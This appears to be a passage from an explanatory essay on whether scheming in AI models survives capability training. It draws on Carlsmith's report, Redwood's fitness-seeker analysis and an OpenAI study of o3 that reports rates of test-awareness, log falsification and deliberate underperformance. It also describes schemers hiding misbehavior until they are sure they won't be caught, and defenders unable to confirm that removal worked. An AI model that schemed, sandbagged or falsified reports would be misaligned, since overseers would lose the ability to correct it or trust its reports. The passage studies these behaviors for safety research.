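Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses models that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Such a model would have to understand its situation, predict how people will respond and plan ahead. It would need the same abilities for honest work, so a scheming disposition would overlap heavily with general reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this overlap would make the disposition hard to remove.

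On one view, capability training would preserve or even strengthen scheming. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many predictions about what AI systems will want assume that reinforcement learning favors motivations whose behavior earns high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* names three families of motivation that fit training as well as possible: seeking influence over the model's deployed behavior (or something close to it), seeking some further consequence of that influence, which is scheming, and a patchwork of other motives that together produce equally fit behavior. If a schemer earns as much reward as any rival, reward gives no gradient against scheming. Carlsmith also considers the hypothesis that a model can protect its goals by behaving as training rewards, and that the goals then stop changing because training has nothing left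 to correct.

There is some evidence that capability training can reinforce the kind of reasoning involved. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) examined a stretch of reinforcement learning for the reasoning model o3, before any safety training. They found that "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight and reward that goes beyond the scenario in the prompt, became more common in tests of both alignment and capability. In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase.

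However, as reasoning about oversight increased, misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change in a scenario that tested whether the model would falsify its answers to a safety board. Later training, which included alignment training, had mixed effects. In a test of falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped this reasoning or only stopped writing it down. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. These results support positive overlap between capability training and a skill that scheming requires, but they don't show that training reinforces a goal of gaining power.

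The opposing view separates the goal from the reasoning that serves it. On this view, removing a scheming disposition requires changing what the planning is for, which a fairly small part of the network might determine. The ability to plan can stay, just as the small edit in the two-weight model didn't require undoing all of τ. Carlsmith also objects that a model's goals may keep changing even while it plays along with training. If many goals would lead the model to play along, training doesn't hold any one of them in place, and noise could move the model from one to another. Training also pushes against whatever makes a schemer deliberately underperform or sabotage its work, because doing so gives up some reward.

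If scheming fits training as well as its rivals do, so that a schemer and a well-meaning model behave identically on the training tasks, then replacing one with the other doesn't change performance on those tasks. Training on reward then doesn't erode scheming, and removing it doesn't lower reward. This holds only if the two models are equally capable. It may also fail locally, because the two could lie far apart in weight space with much worse models in between, and ½δᵀFδ describes only small edits.

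Shared reasoning is therefore a better reason to expect scheming to survive capability training than to expect that removing it would substantially reduce capabilities. The implanted backdoors are weak evidence on either point. Their developers trained the behavior in directly, and repeating a phrase after a tag takes no planning, so the behavior's persistence doesn't show that a model was protecting a goal.

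A defender would lack J, because computing it requires inputs on which scheming changes the model's output, and Carlsmith expects that schemers might avoid any misbehavior until they are very confident of not being caught. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can check whether an edit worked. But a defender dealing with a schemer could subtract a vector estimated from the wrong examples, see good behavior on every test, and be unable to tell whether the disposition was gone.
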